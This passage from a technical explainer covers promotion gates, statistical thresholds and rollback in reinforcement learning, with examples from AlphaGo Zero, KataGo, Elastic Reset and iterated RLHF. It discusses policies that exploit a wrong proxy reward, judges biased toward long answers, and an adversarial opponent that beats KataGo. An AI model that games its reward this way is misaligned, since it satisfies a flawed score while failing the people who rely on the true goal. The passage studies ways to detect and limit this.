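Rollback helps more when someone also repairs the reward. Suppose a developer discovers the exploit and corrects its proxy reward to 0. One more round from the restored policy then raises the true reward from 0.70 to 0.87. Without the gate, the developer might have discovered the exploit only after round ten. The same repair would then raise the true reward from 0.12 to 0.27 in one round, and passing 0.87 would take four rounds.

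## High-confidence policy improvement: setting the threshold as a statistical test

Developers usually have to estimate a policy's true reward from a limited number of answers or trials, so a worse candidate sometimes scores higher than the reference. To set a threshold with a statistical test, the developer chooses an acceptable chance of promoting a worse policy, then calculates how much higher than the reference a candidate must score.

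### Testing a candidate on data that did not select it

Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh (2015), in *High Confidence Policy Improvement*, designed a statistical test for accepting a new policy in problems like online advertising, where running a bad policy is costly. The user picks a minimum performance ρ₋, such as the estimated performance of the current policy, and an error rate δ, such as 5 percent. The algorithm either returns a new policy or reports that it found none, and the chance that it returns a policy performing below ρ₋ is at most δ. It uses a record of past trials, including the probability the old policy assigned to each action it took.

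1. Put a fifth of the trials in a training set and the rest in a test set.
2. Use the training set to pick a single candidate, the policy with the best predicted performance among those predicted to pass the test. If there are none, take the policy with the highest predicted lower bound.
3. On the test set, compute a *lower confidence bound* on the candidate's performance, a number that falls below the true performance with probability at least 1 − δ.
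4. Return the candidate if the bound is at least ρ₋. Otherwise, keep the current policy.

The split prevents the multiple comparisons problem because only one candidate reaches the test set. If two bad candidates each have a chance δ of passing by luck, the chance that at least one passes can be as high as 2δ, and a real search involves far more than two candidates.

Since the candidate has never run, the algorithm estimates its performance by *importance sampling*. For each action in a recorded trial, it divides the candidate's probability of taking that action by the old policy's probability. The product of these ratios is the trial's weight. If every action in a ten-step trial is 1.2 times as likely under the candidate, the weight is 1.2¹⁰ ≈ 6.2. The algorithm multiplies each trial's total reward by its weight and averages the results. This average is correct in expectation, but a few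 trials with very large weights can dominate it.

Thomas and colleagues compare three lower bounds. The most cautious is a *concentration inequality*, which caps each weighted reward at a value c and then computes

mean − s · √(2 ln(2/δ) / n) − 7c · ln(2/δ) / (3(n − 1)),

where n is the number of test trials and s is the standard deviation of the capped values. It makes no assumption about the shape of their distribution. *Student's t-test* assumes that the sample mean is normally distributed, and for δ = 0.05 and large n it subtracts only about 1.65 · s/√n. With n = 1,000, s = 1 and c = 5, the concentration inequality subtracts 0.13 and the t-test 0.05. The *bootstrap* draws 2,000 new samples from the data, with replacement, to see how much the mean varies, and corrects for skew. Both the t-test and the bootstrap can exceed the permitted error rate on some distributions.

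In a simulation with a skewed distribution and a permitted error rate of 5 percent, the concentration inequality produced no errors in 100,000 repetitions at each sample size. The bootstrap's error rate stayed close to 5 percent throughout, and the t-test's rose toward 5 percent as the samples grew.

The main experiments used a small grid world, a standard control task called Mountain Car, and an advertising problem built from a large company's data. On Mountain Car, the basic algorithm with the concentration inequality found a safe improvement from 900 trials, while the bootstrap needed as few as 50. The algorithms wrongly classified a policy as safe in fewer than 0.6 percent of cases on Mountain Car and never on the other two tasks. Thomas and colleagues also tried Kakade and Langford's conservative policy iteration on the grid world, but it needed more trials to make a single change than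 the whole experiment used.

Developers of language models can usually skip importance sampling, because they can have the candidate answer test prompts before anyone relies on it. *Diverse Exploration for Fast and Safe Policy Improvement* (Cohen, Yu and Wright, 2018) points out that data from one deployed policy give the most precise estimates for candidates that resemble it, so those candidates pass the test more easily. A test based on such data therefore works partly like a trust region, and running the candidate directly removes this side effect.

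Like the trust-region guarantees, this one applies to the recorded reward, even if that reward is only a proxy.

### Keeping the baseline for some decisions

A test of this kind accepts or rejects a policy as a whole, but the data may strongly support some of a candidate's changes and offer almost no evidence for others. *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping* (SPIBB; Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet des Combes, 2019) instead applies a threshold to each action in each state. If the action appears in that state fewer than a chosen minimum number of times in the data, the new policy copies the baseline's probability for it. The new policy can change the probabilities of the other actions. Suppose the baseline gives three actions probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the data contain too few examples of the third. The new policy keeps the third at 0.2 and moves the remaining 0.8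 to whichever of the other two has the higher estimated value.

With high probability, the resulting policy is at most slightly worse than the baseline, and the possible shortfall shrinks as the required count rises. A higher required count also keeps more of the baseline in place, which leaves less room to improve. In a looser variant, the policy may lower the probability of a rare action but not raise it. This variant loses the formal guarantee, but in Laroche and colleagues' experiments it was even safer than the original and performed better in most settings. They also note that the data needed for tests based on importance sampling can grow exponentially with trial length, a problem SPIBB avoids.

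SPIBB has no direct counterpart in language-model training, where most prompts and responses are too varied to count. A KL penalty also keeps a policy near its baseline, but it does so whether the evidence for a change is strong or weak. Counting would not help against a wrong reward either, because a policy that produces an exploit thousands of times generates plenty of data about it, all showing a high proxy reward.

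*Policy Learning with Abstention* (Sawarni, Jin and colleagues, 2026) combines the two approaches for choices between two options, such as whether to treat a patient. Its algorithm uses part of the data to find the policy that scores best, along with others whose scores are too close to tell apart. Where these policies disagree, the learner can abstain and the baseline decides instead. A test on held-out data then checks whether the combined policy beats the baseline.

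The algorithm repeats this with several settings that encourage more or less abstention. With five settings and a total error rate of 5 percent, each test gets 1 percent, so a candidate must beat the baseline by 2.33 standard errors instead of 1.65. In more than 2,000 simulated repetitions, the method kept its error rate at or below 5 percent. With about 1,000 or more data points, it improved on the baseline more often than the tests of Thomas and colleagues did. With 500 or fewer, testing only the best-scoring policy worked better.

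### What a series of promotions guarantees

In an anchored loop, each promoted policy becomes the reference for the next comparison. *Automated Driving with Evolution Capability* (2024) uses the bootstrap in such a loop, replacing a driving policy only when the lower bound on the candidate's performance exceeds the current policy's estimated performance.

The total improvement from such a loop has a simple lower bound. Suppose that at every gate the measured gain is within e of the true gain, and that a candidate passes only if its measured gain is at least t. The true gain of each promoted candidate is then at least t − e. Because each comparison starts where the last promotion ended, the gains add up, and K promotions raise the true reward by at least

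K(t − e).

With t = 0.05 and e = 0.03, each promotion raises the true reward by at least 0.02, so ten promotions raise it by at least 0.20. A policy that starts at 0.2 on a scale that ends at 1 can therefore be promoted at most 0.8/0.02 = 40 times. If t is smaller than e, the guarantee disappears, and each promotion may lower the true reward by up to e − t.

A candidate whose true gain is at least t + e always passes. One with a smaller gain may fail, even if it is a real improvement. Training can still keep that improvement by continuing from the rejected candidate while the reference stays unchanged, so several small gains can add up to one that passes.

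The size of e depends on how many test prompts the developer uses. Suppose both policies answer the same m prompts, a fresh set for each comparison, and the difference in reward on any prompt lies between −1 and 1. By *Hoeffding's inequality*, a standard bound on sampling error, all N comparisons stay within

e = √( 2 ln(2N/δ) / m )

with probability at least 1 − δ. For 20 comparisons, δ = 0.05 and 200 prompts, e is 0.26, so only a threshold above 0.26 guarantees progress. With 10,000 prompts, e falls to 0.037. These figures allow for the worst possible distribution of rewards, and the typical error is much smaller.

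#### A biased validation score

More test prompts reduce noise but not bias. Bias matters when it differs between the candidate and the reference, because an equal error in both scores cancels when the gate subtracts one from the other. Suppose a judge model overrates long answers and the candidate writes longer ones than the reference, which adds 0.06 to its score. With a threshold of 0.05, the candidate can pass even if it is 0.01 worse than the reference, however many prompts the developer uses.

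If b₀ is the amount by which the judge overrates the starting policy and b_K is the amount by which it overrates the policy after K promotions, the guarantee becomes

K(t − e) − (b_K − b₀).

The intermediate biases cancel, so the total loss depends only on how much more the judge overrates the last policy than the first. That difference is likely to grow when the judge shares an error with the training reward, because training then favours the responses the judge overrates. In the three-response example, the exact gate stopped at a true reward of 0.70. If the validation judge gave the exploit half credit, the gate would accept one more round and stop at 0.69. With 90 percent credit, it would stop at 0.61.

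### False promotions and false rejections

Raising the threshold makes it harder for a worse policy to pass by luck, but it also makes the gate reject more real improvements. The same example shows the size of the trade-off. Suppose the gate estimates true reward without bias from 200 fresh test answers per policy, each right or wrong. The harmful fourth round lowers the true reward from 0.704 to 0.694. The standard error of the measured difference is

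√( (0.704 · 0.296 + 0.694 · 0.306) / 200 ) ≈ 0.046,

more than four times the fall itself. To pass a threshold of 0.02, the measurement must be too high by 0.03, or 0.65 standard errors, which happens about 26 percent of the time. The table compares this with the chance of rejecting the third round's rise from 0.599 to 0.704, the last and smallest of the three helpful changes.

| Threshold | Answers per policy | Passes the fall to 0.694 | Rejects the rise to 0.704 |
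|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 200 | 26% | 4% |
| 0.075 | 200 | 3% | 26% |
| 0.129 | 200 | 0.1% | 69% |
| 0.02 | 2,000 | 2% | less than 0.1% |

With 200 answers, a 5 percent test requires a threshold of roughly 0.075 when the two policies are equally good. This threshold prevents most false promotions but rejects a ten-point improvement about a quarter of the time. With 2,000 answers, a threshold of 0.02 keeps both error rates low.

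The false promotion loses only 0.01 in true reward, while the false rejection gives up 0.105, at least until the next attempt. If the gate promotes the worse policy, the next round would lower the true reward from 0.694 to 0.611, but a candidate that much worse passes the 0.02 threshold only 1.5 percent of the time. Most of a noisy gate's mistakes therefore involve small changes. A developer who can easily undo a promotion may prefer the lower threshold, but one whose policy acts on patients or customers may not.

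#### Many gates in a row

A 5 percent error rate applies to a single test. If a run has twenty gates with independent tests and no candidate is actually better, the chance of at least one false promotion is 1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64 percent.

In their original paper, Thomas and colleagues also describe an algorithm that repeats the test as new trials arrive. They put the chance of accepting at least one bad policy over k rounds at no more than 2δ, however large k is. *Errata for “High Confidence Policy Improvement”, ICML 2015* (Thomas, 2017) corrected this limit to kδ. With δ at 5 percent, the corrected limit reaches 100 percent at twenty rounds and so guarantees nothing. It is an open question whether the lower limit of 1 − (1 − δ)^k holds for this algorithm, because the rounds share training data and are not independent.

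The simplest remedy is the *Bonferroni correction*, which divides the permitted error by the number of tests. Twenty gates with a total error of 5 percent get 0.25 percent each. With 200 answers per policy, this raises the threshold from 0.075 to 0.129, and the gate rejects the ten-point improvement 69 percent of the time. More data can make up for this. To accept that improvement 95 percent of the time, a single 5 percent test needs about 430 answers per policy, and each of the twenty corrected tests needs about 770.

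### Overfitting to a reused validation set

These calculations assume fresh test answers at every gate. Many teams instead reuse one set of questions for a whole project, so their later candidates depend on earlier scores. When a candidate fails, a developer may change the reward, the data or the learning rate and try again on the same questions. Over many attempts, this selects changes that suit those questions, even if nobody trains on them.

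In an extreme case, someone fills in 200 answer sheets at random for the same 200 yes-or-no questions and learns only each sheet's score. By chance, some sheets score slightly above half and others slightly below. The person reverses every answer on the sheets that scored below half, then submits the majority vote of all 200 sheets. The scores alone leak enough information about the correct answers that this final sheet scores about 79 percent on average, but it would score 50 percent on new questions, the same as guessing.

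Blum and Hardt (2015) studied the same problem in machine-learning competitions, where entrants see their scores on a public leaderboard. Their *Ladder* mechanism limits what each submission reveals:

1. Measure the submission on the hidden test set.
2. If it beats the best score reported so far by more than a fixed margin, round its score to a multiple of the margin and report it as the new best.
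3. Otherwise, repeat the old best score.

Almost all the random answer sheets would get the same reply, so an entrant could not tell which to reverse. The proof relies on the replies revealing little information. With a margin of 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1, the best score can change only about 20 times, so there are relatively few possible histories of replies. The test set only has to be accurate for the relatively few submissions that an entrant could have built from those histories.

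For k submissions and n test examples, the Ladder's error in the reported best score is at most of order (log(kn)/n)^(1/3). If the leaderboard instead reports every score in full, the error can grow roughly as √(k/n), which makes the reported best score useless once k approaches n. The Ladder's error hardly depends on k, but it shrinks more slowly than the error from full reporting as the test set grows.

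An update threshold resembles the Ladder's margin, but it gives the same protection only if the developer also withholds the scores of rejected candidates. Most training dashboards show every score at every checkpoint. Using those scores to choose the next experiment creates the same problem as the random answer sheets, though it is usually much milder.

Thomas and colleagues faced the same choice in their repeated algorithm, which has one version that discards its test data after each accepted policy and another that keeps the data. Keeping the data breaks the strict guarantee, because earlier test results influence which policies run next and therefore which candidates the algorithm proposes. They still recommend keeping it, because the test set grows with every round and they expect the bias to be small. This version produced the low error rates in their experiments, which supports their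 recommendation at least on those simple tasks.

### Gates in current use

The advice for language models in Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, a practitioner's book subtitled *What Broke & Why*, starts from the noise between training runs. To detect a difference Δ between two training methods, a developer needs about

(1.96 + 0.84)² · 2σ² / Δ²

runs of each, where σ is the standard deviation between runs that differ only in their random seed. The constants correspond to a 5 percent two-sided test that detects a real difference 80 percent of the time. Verma measured a σ of about 5 points, which means 16 runs per method to confirm a 5-point gain and 99 to confirm a 2-point gain. In one of Verma's own comparisons, a single run suggested that ordinary 16-bit training beat a compressed 4-bit version by 6.7 points on competition mathematics. With four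 seeds the order reversed, and the remaining difference of 2.5 points was not significant.

Verma's main promotion gate requires a checkpoint's gain to exceed this seed noise. That is sensible for claiming that a training method works, but the gate in an anchored loop has a different purpose. It compares two frozen policies, so its main source of noise is the sample of test answers. Verma's minimum of 500 answers removes little of this sampling noise. For two policies scoring near 50 percent, tested on separate samples of 500, the 95 percent margin on the difference is about 6 points.

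The other gates are meant to catch damage that the main score might miss. They block a checkpoint if more than about 5 percent of its outputs have formatting errors, or if a gain coincides with a large KL divergence from the reference. Low entropy, meaning that the policy has become very predictable, can accompany real learning, so it blocks promotion only if the rewards within each group have also become uniform and the held-out score has stopped changing. Verma tells developers to set all thresholds before the run, because choosing them afterwards is another way to overfit.

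#### ReForge compares policies under identical conditions

*ReForge* (He and Liu, 2026) gates updates to a video streaming system. A short list of rules determines which of five fixed controllers chooses the picture quality. Whenever the service reaches a new kind of network, a language model rewrites the rules. The system deploys the new rules only if they raise the average score over all networks served so far by at least 0.01 and no network's score falls more than 0.01 below its previous best. Because the recorded best never goes down, small losses cannot add up over many revisions.

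He and Liu play the old and new rules through identical episodes with identical random delays, so most of the noise cancels in the difference. Their threshold of 0.01 would otherwise look too small, because a single policy's average score varies by 0.026 between random seeds even with 8,192 simulated episodes per network in each test. Pairing also helps with language models. If two policies answer the same 200 questions and their verdicts differ on only one question in ten, the standard error in the example above falls from 0.046 to 0.022. The chance of missing the fall to 0.694 at a threshold of 0.02 then drops from 26 to 9 percent.

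The test uses a different random seed from the measurements given to the language model, so rules gain no advantage from fitting the noise in those measurements. The model also receives the results of earlier tests, but it makes only about 13 attempts per run, which limits overfitting.

The gate accepted 12 of 40 candidates over three runs. The average score on nine sets of network data rose from 1.43 to 1.79, while the score on the five original sets barely changed, from 1.583 to 1.581. For comparison, He and Liu retrained a small neural network to choose the controller. All 24 retrained versions did better on the newest network but worse on at least one old one, so the gate rejected them all. Without the gate, the score on the original networks fell from 1.548 to 1.436, but the overall average ended slightly higher, at 1.518 compared with 1.496 with it.

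Small gains can also accumulate outside the reference. In one run, the gate rejected four candidates in a row because they improved only one network, too little to raise the average by 0.01. The language model later combined the same change with two others, and the combined version passed.

#### InvEvolve adds a margin for bias

Huang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *InvEvolve*, have a language model write rules for ordering stock. The system replays each candidate on past demand and compares it with two policies, a fixed reference chosen for the period and the best policy found so far, called the champion. To become the new champion, a candidate must meet two conditions:

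- lower bound on its gain over the reference ≥ ξ
- lower bound on its gain over the champion ≥ ε + ξ

Here ε is the required improvement, and ξ allows for a biased validation score by bounding how far the gain measured on past demand can differ from the gain in future use. The lower bounds subtract a Hoeffding margin that already accounts for every comparison in the period.

If the bounds and ξ hold, every promoted policy is at least as good as the reference in actual use and at least ε better than the previous champion. This is the K(t − e) guarantee with the total error built into the threshold. Promotion requires a measured gain of at least ε plus ξ plus the sampling margin. Since the error is at most ξ plus the sampling margin, K promotions within a period gain at least Kε.

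The paper also gives a lower bound on the chance that the search finds such an improvement. If each of J attempts has a probability of at least q of producing a candidate good enough to pass, the probability of at least one valid promotion is at least 1 − δ − (1 − q)^J. With q = 0.1, J = 30 and δ = 0.05, this bound is about 91 percent. If the model cannot produce such a candidate, q is 0, and the system keeps a policy it has already certified.

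Both conditions behind the guarantee are hard to check. Developers must estimate ξ from past changes in demand, and a new kind of change can exceed that estimate. The sampling margin must also remain valid even though the language model reads the results of each replay before it writes the next candidate. If every candidate is tested on the same historical data, later candidates can fit the quirks of those data, so counting the comparisons in advance does not ensure that the margin is valid.

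## AlphaGo Zero's 55 percent rule and its removal in AlphaZero

In October, DeepMind (2017) announced AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned the board game Go entirely by playing against itself. A new version of its neural network had to beat the current best version by a clear margin before it could generate training games. AlphaZero, the successor DeepMind published in December, dropped this gate and beat AlphaGo Zero after a similar amount of training. Both programs learned from the real results of games, so comparing them shows what a gate adds when the reward is almost always right.

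### The evaluator

AlphaGo Zero's network takes a board position and outputs a probability for each move and an estimate of who will win. To choose a move, the program runs a *Monte Carlo tree search*, which explores possible continuations in 1,600 simulations and spends most of them on the moves that look strongest. The search usually finds better moves than the network does alone, so the network can improve by imitating it. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, describe a loop whose parts run in parallel:

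1. The best network so far plays 25,000 games against itself, with some randomness to vary the moves.
2. A learner trains on positions from the most recent 500,000 games. It adjusts its own copy of the network to predict the search's choice of moves and the winner of each game.
3. Every 1,000 training steps, the learner saves a checkpoint.
4. The evaluator plays 400 games between the checkpoint and the best network. If the checkpoint wins more than 55 percent, it takes over the self-play games and becomes the opponent for later checkpoints.

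Silver and colleagues set the threshold above 50 percent "to avoid selecting on noise alone". A checkpoint must win at least 221 of 400 games to pass. One exactly as strong as the best network wins 200 games on average, with a standard deviation of 10, so it passes about 2 percent of the time. A checkpoint that would win 55 percent of games in the long run passes 48 percent of the time, and one that would win 60 percent passes 98 percent of the time. These figures assume independent games. Both players always chose the move with the most simulations, so some games may have been alike, which would make the test noisier.

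The rule made false promotions rare but caused many false rejections. A false rejection did little harm because it did not roll back the learner. Training continued from the same weights, so the next checkpoint had all the training of the rejected one plus another 1,000 steps.

When the evaluator rejected a checkpoint, the old champion kept playing the self-play games, and the rejection did not directly change the weights in training. If the learner had become unstable, the evaluator would have kept its checkpoints out of self-play, but the learner would have had to recover by training on the champion's games.

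The first full run took three days, with 700,000 training steps and 4.9 million self-play games. Testing every checkpoint would have required 700 matches totaling 280,000 games, about 6 percent of the number of self-play games. The program trained in this run beat AlphaGo Lee, the version that defeated the champion Lee Sedol in 2016, by 100 games to 0.

### AlphaZero and its replications

In *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017) extended AlphaGo Zero's method to chess and to shogi, a Japanese relative of chess. AlphaZero continually trains a single network and always uses its latest weights for self-play games. In Go, it beat a version of AlphaGo Zero trained for three days by 60 games to 40.

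This match doesn't isolate the effect of the gate, because AlphaZero also trained on batches twice as large, did not exploit the symmetries of the Go board, and used 5,000 specialized processors for self-play. DeepMind's later program MuZero also generates its games without a validation step, according to *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (2024).

*ELF OpenGo* (Tian, Ma and colleagues, 2019), Facebook's open reimplementation of AlphaZero, provides a more direct comparison. The team trained one small network with a gate and one without, for 12 hours each, and the network trained without a gate won all 100 games against the other. They attribute this to throughput, because without a gate the parts of the system spend less time waiting for one another and more training fits into the same time. The experiment shows that the gated procedure was much slower on their system,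 but not that the gate made bad choices or that the gated network would have remained weaker after a longer run.

*SAI* (2019), a project on a smaller 9×9 board, also promoted every new network automatically and reported fast, stable learning with as few as 2,000 games per network. In a second run, its developers saved ten checkpoints at a time, matched each against the previous network and promoted the best of the ten, with no minimum win rate.

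In March 2018, the developers of Leela Chess Zero, a volunteer project based on AlphaZero, stopped requiring a 55 percent win rate and began accepting any network that measured no more than 50 Elo points worse than its predecessor (Linscott, 2018, *Promoting up to -50 ELO matches now*). A 50-point deficit on the Elo rating scale corresponds to scoring about 43 percent. One developer explained in the discussion that faster feedback would help the network escape local optima, where every small change makes it weaker even though much stronger play is possible. The new threshold would still reject networks damaged by software bugs or badly chosen training settings.

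Some users objected that small losses could add up. One pointed out that the project had just accepted three networks measured at 46, 28 and 18 points below their predecessors, a total of 92, although it would have rejected a single drop of 56 points. A fixed reference would prevent this slow decline.

### KataGo's lighter gate

KataGo, an open-source Go program, reintroduced a gate in training. A candidate network must win at least 100 of 200 games against the network that currently generates the self-play games (Wu, 2020, *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go*). The table compares this gate with AlphaGo Zero's, again assuming independent games.

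| Candidate's true win rate | Chance of passing AlphaGo Zero's gate | Chance of passing KataGo's gate |
|---|---|---|
| 45% | less than 0.01% | 9% |
| 50% | 2% | 53% |
| 52% | 11% | 74% |
| 55% | 48% | 93% |
| 60% | 98% | 99.8% |

KataGo's gate accepts most small improvements and about half of all candidates that are no better. It still almost always blocks clearly worse candidates. A candidate with a true win rate of 40 percent passes about 0.2 percent of the time.

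Wu also reduces noise in the test. Each candidate is a weighted average of several recent snapshots of the learner's weights, which smooths out short-term swings. The test games leave out the handicaps and most of the randomness used to vary self-play games. The gate used 2 of the 28 GPUs in the main run. That run surpassed ELF OpenGo's final network with about one-fiftieth of the computation, so training can be efficient with a gate that uses little computation. Wu measured the effect of removing six other components but not the gate, so the gate's contribution is unknown.

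KataGo's *Selfplay Training* guide describes the gate as optional. According to the guide, training is faster and works "perfectly fine" without it, but a gate can help at the start of a project to find bugs and confirm that the network is getting stronger.

### Why removing the gate did little harm

The main reason is probably that the reward was correct. If an unlucky update weakens the network, the winner of each game is still scored correctly under the rules. When the network starts to favour a bad move, the search and the added randomness can turn up replies that refute the move, and training on the results makes the network less likely to play it. With a wrong reward, further training can reinforce the bad behaviour instead, as in the three-response example.

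The search also limits how much a weaker checkpoint can harm the training data. After a longer run of 40 days, AlphaGo Zero had an Elo rating of 5,185 with search and 3,055 when it played the network's preferred move without search. The search had five seconds per move in that evaluation, compared with about 0.4 seconds in training, so the gap during training was probably smaller. Even so, a slightly weaker checkpoint with search could produce moves far better than the learner's own first choices. Most RLHF and RLVR training has no comparable source of improved answers, because the policy learns from the scores of its own samples.

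A bad checkpoint also supplies only a small part of the training data. ELF OpenGo's machines played about 13 games per training step, and the learner drew on the latest 500,000 games. A network that stayed in use for 1,000 steps would supply about 13,000 games, or 2.6 percent of those 500,000.

Tian and colleagues found that strength varied widely from one checkpoint to the next, even after they lowered the learning rate. They chose their final network by comparing checkpoints with one another, and it came from 1.29 million steps into a run of 1.5 million. Developers can therefore train without a gate, but they still need a test to choose which network to release.

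#### Errors in the recorded winner

The recorded winner was occasionally wrong because AlphaGo Zero, to save computation, resigned games that it evaluated as lost, including some that it could have won. Silver and colleagues played 10 percent of games to the end to measure how often it resigned winnable games, and set the resignation rule to keep that rate below 5 percent.

These errors are systematic because they depend on the network's own judgment. Early in Tian and colleagues' main run, the network overestimated White's chances, so Black resigned too soon. Each early resignation added a White win to the training data, which could reinforce the mistake. Their system corrected for this by sampling equal numbers of Black and White wins. Wu removed resignation from KataGo's self-play games and finished lost games with a search that used less computation, partly to get less biased training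 data.

Both remedies changed the data. A gate might have missed the problem, because two networks with the same bias would resign the same winnable positions in their test games. KataGo's test games end early only if both networks have evaluated the position as lost for five turns. This protects against a mistake by one network but not a mistake that both share.

AlphaZero's success without a gate is weak evidence about training on a wrong reward, because a gate would have measured almost the same thing as the reward. It could have detected noise and instability, but revealed little about whether the objective was wrong. *Score vs. Winrate in Score-Based Games* (2022) describes a set-up closer to the problem of proxy rewards. Its Go networks train to win by as many points as possible, but a new network replaces the best one only if it wins at least 55 percent of 400 games. A player that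 is ahead can sometimes raise its expected margin by taking risks that make losing more likely. A gate based on wins can reject a network that takes such risks too often, while a gate based on points might promote it.

### Beating the last champion is not the same as getting stronger

Even with correct game results, AlphaGo Zero's gate tested each candidate only against the current champion. Suppose network B beats A, C beats B, and A beats C, each in 60 percent of games, as in rock-paper-scissors. The gate could promote B, then C, then a network that plays like A, and each would have a 98 percent chance of passing the 55 percent rule. The three measured gains would add up to about 211 Elo points, although the final network plays exactly like the first.

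The guarantee that K promotions raise performance by at least K(t − e) requires gains to add up on a single scale. It fails here because the win rate is measured against the latest champion, which changes after every promotion.

Tian and colleagues saw some of this in practice when they rated their networks in two ways. The first added up the results of matches between successive checkpoints, and this rating rose fairly steadily. The second, *Nash averaging*, used a tournament among all the selected checkpoints and rated each one against a mix of opponents that no single checkpoint could beat on average. It showed a loss of skill between steps 300,000 and 400,000 that did not appear in the first rating. The networks still improved overall. They also became stronger against three fixed opponents from an earlier run, and by the end they won 60 percent of games against the best of these.

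Leela Chess Zero's running total put network 92 at 130 points below network 83, but network 92 came out 20 points ahead when the two played each other. Michel Van den Bergh, a participant in the discussion that followed Linscott's announcement, gave two reasons to distrust the running total. The project used the same matches to select networks and to measure progress, which biases the result. Each match also covered only a few openings, and the preferred openings changed over time, so adding the measured differences did not give an accurate total.

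Testing against more opponents reduces the problem. The Go program in *Mastering the Game of Go with Self-play Experience Replay* (2026) continually updates the latest network's win rates against a pool of earlier ones. KataGo rates the networks in its public training run by playing them against a variety of others to avoid rock-paper-scissors effects. The run has used about 2.1 million rating games alongside 106 million training games. The project warns that its ratings may still be slightly inflated because all the opponents are KataGo networks.

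A pool of opponents drawn from one program's own history can leave out whole styles of play. *Positional adversarial training* describes an opponent trained to defeat KataGo's strongest network of December 2023. The opponent won 91 percent of games by setting up a position in which KataGo gave away two stones for no apparent reason. KataGo's training had already included handwritten positions to counter an earlier attack, but the new one exploited a different weakness. Winning against versions of oneself is only a proxy for winning against anyone, so a gate that draws its opponents from the same training run can miss weaknesses that an outside opponent would exploit.

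## Elastic Reset and iterated RLHF: returning to earlier weights on a schedule

*Language Model Alignment with Elastic Reset* (Noukhovitch, Lavoie and colleagues, 2023) proposed returning the policy to earlier weights at fixed intervals. The method takes little computation and is meant to limit *drift*, the loss of a model's other abilities as training raises its reward. Elastic Reset doesn't check whether the policy has improved before moving it back, so it shows what going back can achieve without a gate. AlphaGo Zero's evaluator, by contrast, tested every checkpoint but never returned the learner to earlier weights.

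### A running average as the point of return

The method keeps three sets of weights: the policy in training θ, the initial model θ₀, and a running average θ̄ that starts at θ₀. After every update, the average moves slightly toward the policy:

θ̄ ← (1 − η) θ + η θ̄,

where η is just below 1. Every n updates, two resets follow:

θ ← θ̄, and then θ̄ ← θ₀.

The first reset pulls the policy back toward its own past. The second keeps the average from drifting further with every cycle.

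How far back the policy goes depends on η and the number of updates between resets, n. After n updates, the initial model still has a weight of ηⁿ in the average. With η = 0.995, that is 61 percent after 100 updates, 8 percent after 500 and less than 1 percent after 1,000. A short interval between resets therefore returns the policy most of the way to the initial model. After a long interval, the average consists mostly of recent versions, with a mean age of about 200 updates.

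Elastic Reset does not reset the *value function*, a second network that PPO trains to predict the final reward from a partly written response. Each new attempt therefore starts with better predictions than the one before. To check that this matters, Noukhovitch and colleagues replaced the trained value function with a frozen reward model. The policy reached the same reward but drifted further. GRPO has no value function, so a reset under GRPO would lose this benefit.

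### Reward and drift on three tasks

In the first task, a translation game, one small network translates French into English and a second translates that English into German. Training uses only French-German sentence pairs, so nothing directly rewards good English. Noukhovitch and colleagues scored the English and German with BLEU, which measures overlap with human translations. Except for the first row, the table gives averages of five runs after 50,000 updates.

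| Method | German (task) | English (drift) |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 23.8 | 36.2 |
| French–English network frozen | 30.8 | 36.3 |
| No protection | 33.2 | 29.6 |
| KL penalty | 33.2 | 30.8 |
| Extra training on French–English pairs | 32.2 | 35.2 |
| Reset to the initial model | 32.5 | 33.3 |
| Reset to the average only | 32.9 | 36.3 |
| Elastic Reset | 33.0 | 36.3 |

Elastic Reset kept nearly all of the gain in German without losing any English. The resets came at updates 23,000 and 46,000, and this timing helped because the final measurement came only 4,000 updates after the second reset. Noukhovitch and colleagues therefore also compared each method's best English score at each level of German, and Elastic Reset scored highest at every level it reached.

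Resetting to the average alone did just as well, which fits the equations. With η = 0.99 and 23,000 updates between resets, the initial model's share of the average is practically zero, so setting the average back to θ₀ should make no difference. If the average followed every update, as the equations state, each reset took the policy back by only about 100 updates. Most of the benefit on this task would then have come from smoothing out recent updates rather than from returning to a much earlier policy.

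In the second task, GPT-2, a language model with 117 million parameters, completed film reviews and earned more reward the more positive they sounded. Drift was the rise in the model's *perplexity* on real reviews, which is higher the worse the model predicts them. Elastic Reset finished with a sentiment score of 0.611 and a perplexity of 33.32, compared with 0.596 and 33.45 for PPO with a KL penalty. Both gaps are smaller than the standard errors, although the curves over the whole run favour Elastic Reset more clearly. On this task, the two resets worked better together than either did alone. Elastic Reset without a KL penalty matched the best result of PPO with a KL penalty.

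The third task is closest to ordinary RLHF. Noukhovitch and colleagues trained LLaMA-7B to answer technical questions from the website Stack Exchange. The reward model, trained on users' votes, picked the more popular of two answers only 64 percent of the time. They scored the final policies with this reward model and two others that differed only in their random seeds. The average reward rose by 0.96 with Elastic Reset and 0.81 with PPO. On HumanEval, a set of programming problems that the reward did not cover, PPO lowered the share solved on the first attempt from 11.0 to 7.8 percent, while Elastic Reset left it at 11.0.

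These results show less drift at a given proxy reward, but not how people would have judged the answers. Noukhovitch and colleagues acknowledge that the experiments had no separate measure of the true reward. They also chose the reset interval by watching for the point where the model seemed to overfit. That judgment partly served as a gate, although varying the interval made little difference to the trade-off on the film reviews.

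*EMA Policy Gradient* (2026) instead uses a running average as the reference policy for the KL penalty. The penalty pulls the policy toward this average throughout training, without any sudden return to earlier weights.

### Where to restart each round of RLHF

After each reset, Elastic Reset trains the policy on the same reward that made it drift, while *iterated RLHF* changes the reward between rounds. In each round, developers collect preferences between the latest policy's answers, train a new reward model on them, and train the policy again. The new comparisons include answers that exploited the previous reward model, so the new model can learn to score them correctly. Developers must also choose which weights the policy starts from in each round.

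Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, compared three starting points over four rounds. They measured the true reward using the gold-reward method of Gao and colleagues, with a 7-billion-parameter gold model in place of people. The policy had 410 million parameters, and most of the proxy reward models had 70 million. In each round, the policy answered 1,000 instructions, the gold model labelled the preferred answers, and PPO trained the policy on a new proxy for 6,000 steps, with a very weak KL penalty (β = 0.0001). They ran nearly every variant with eight random seeds.

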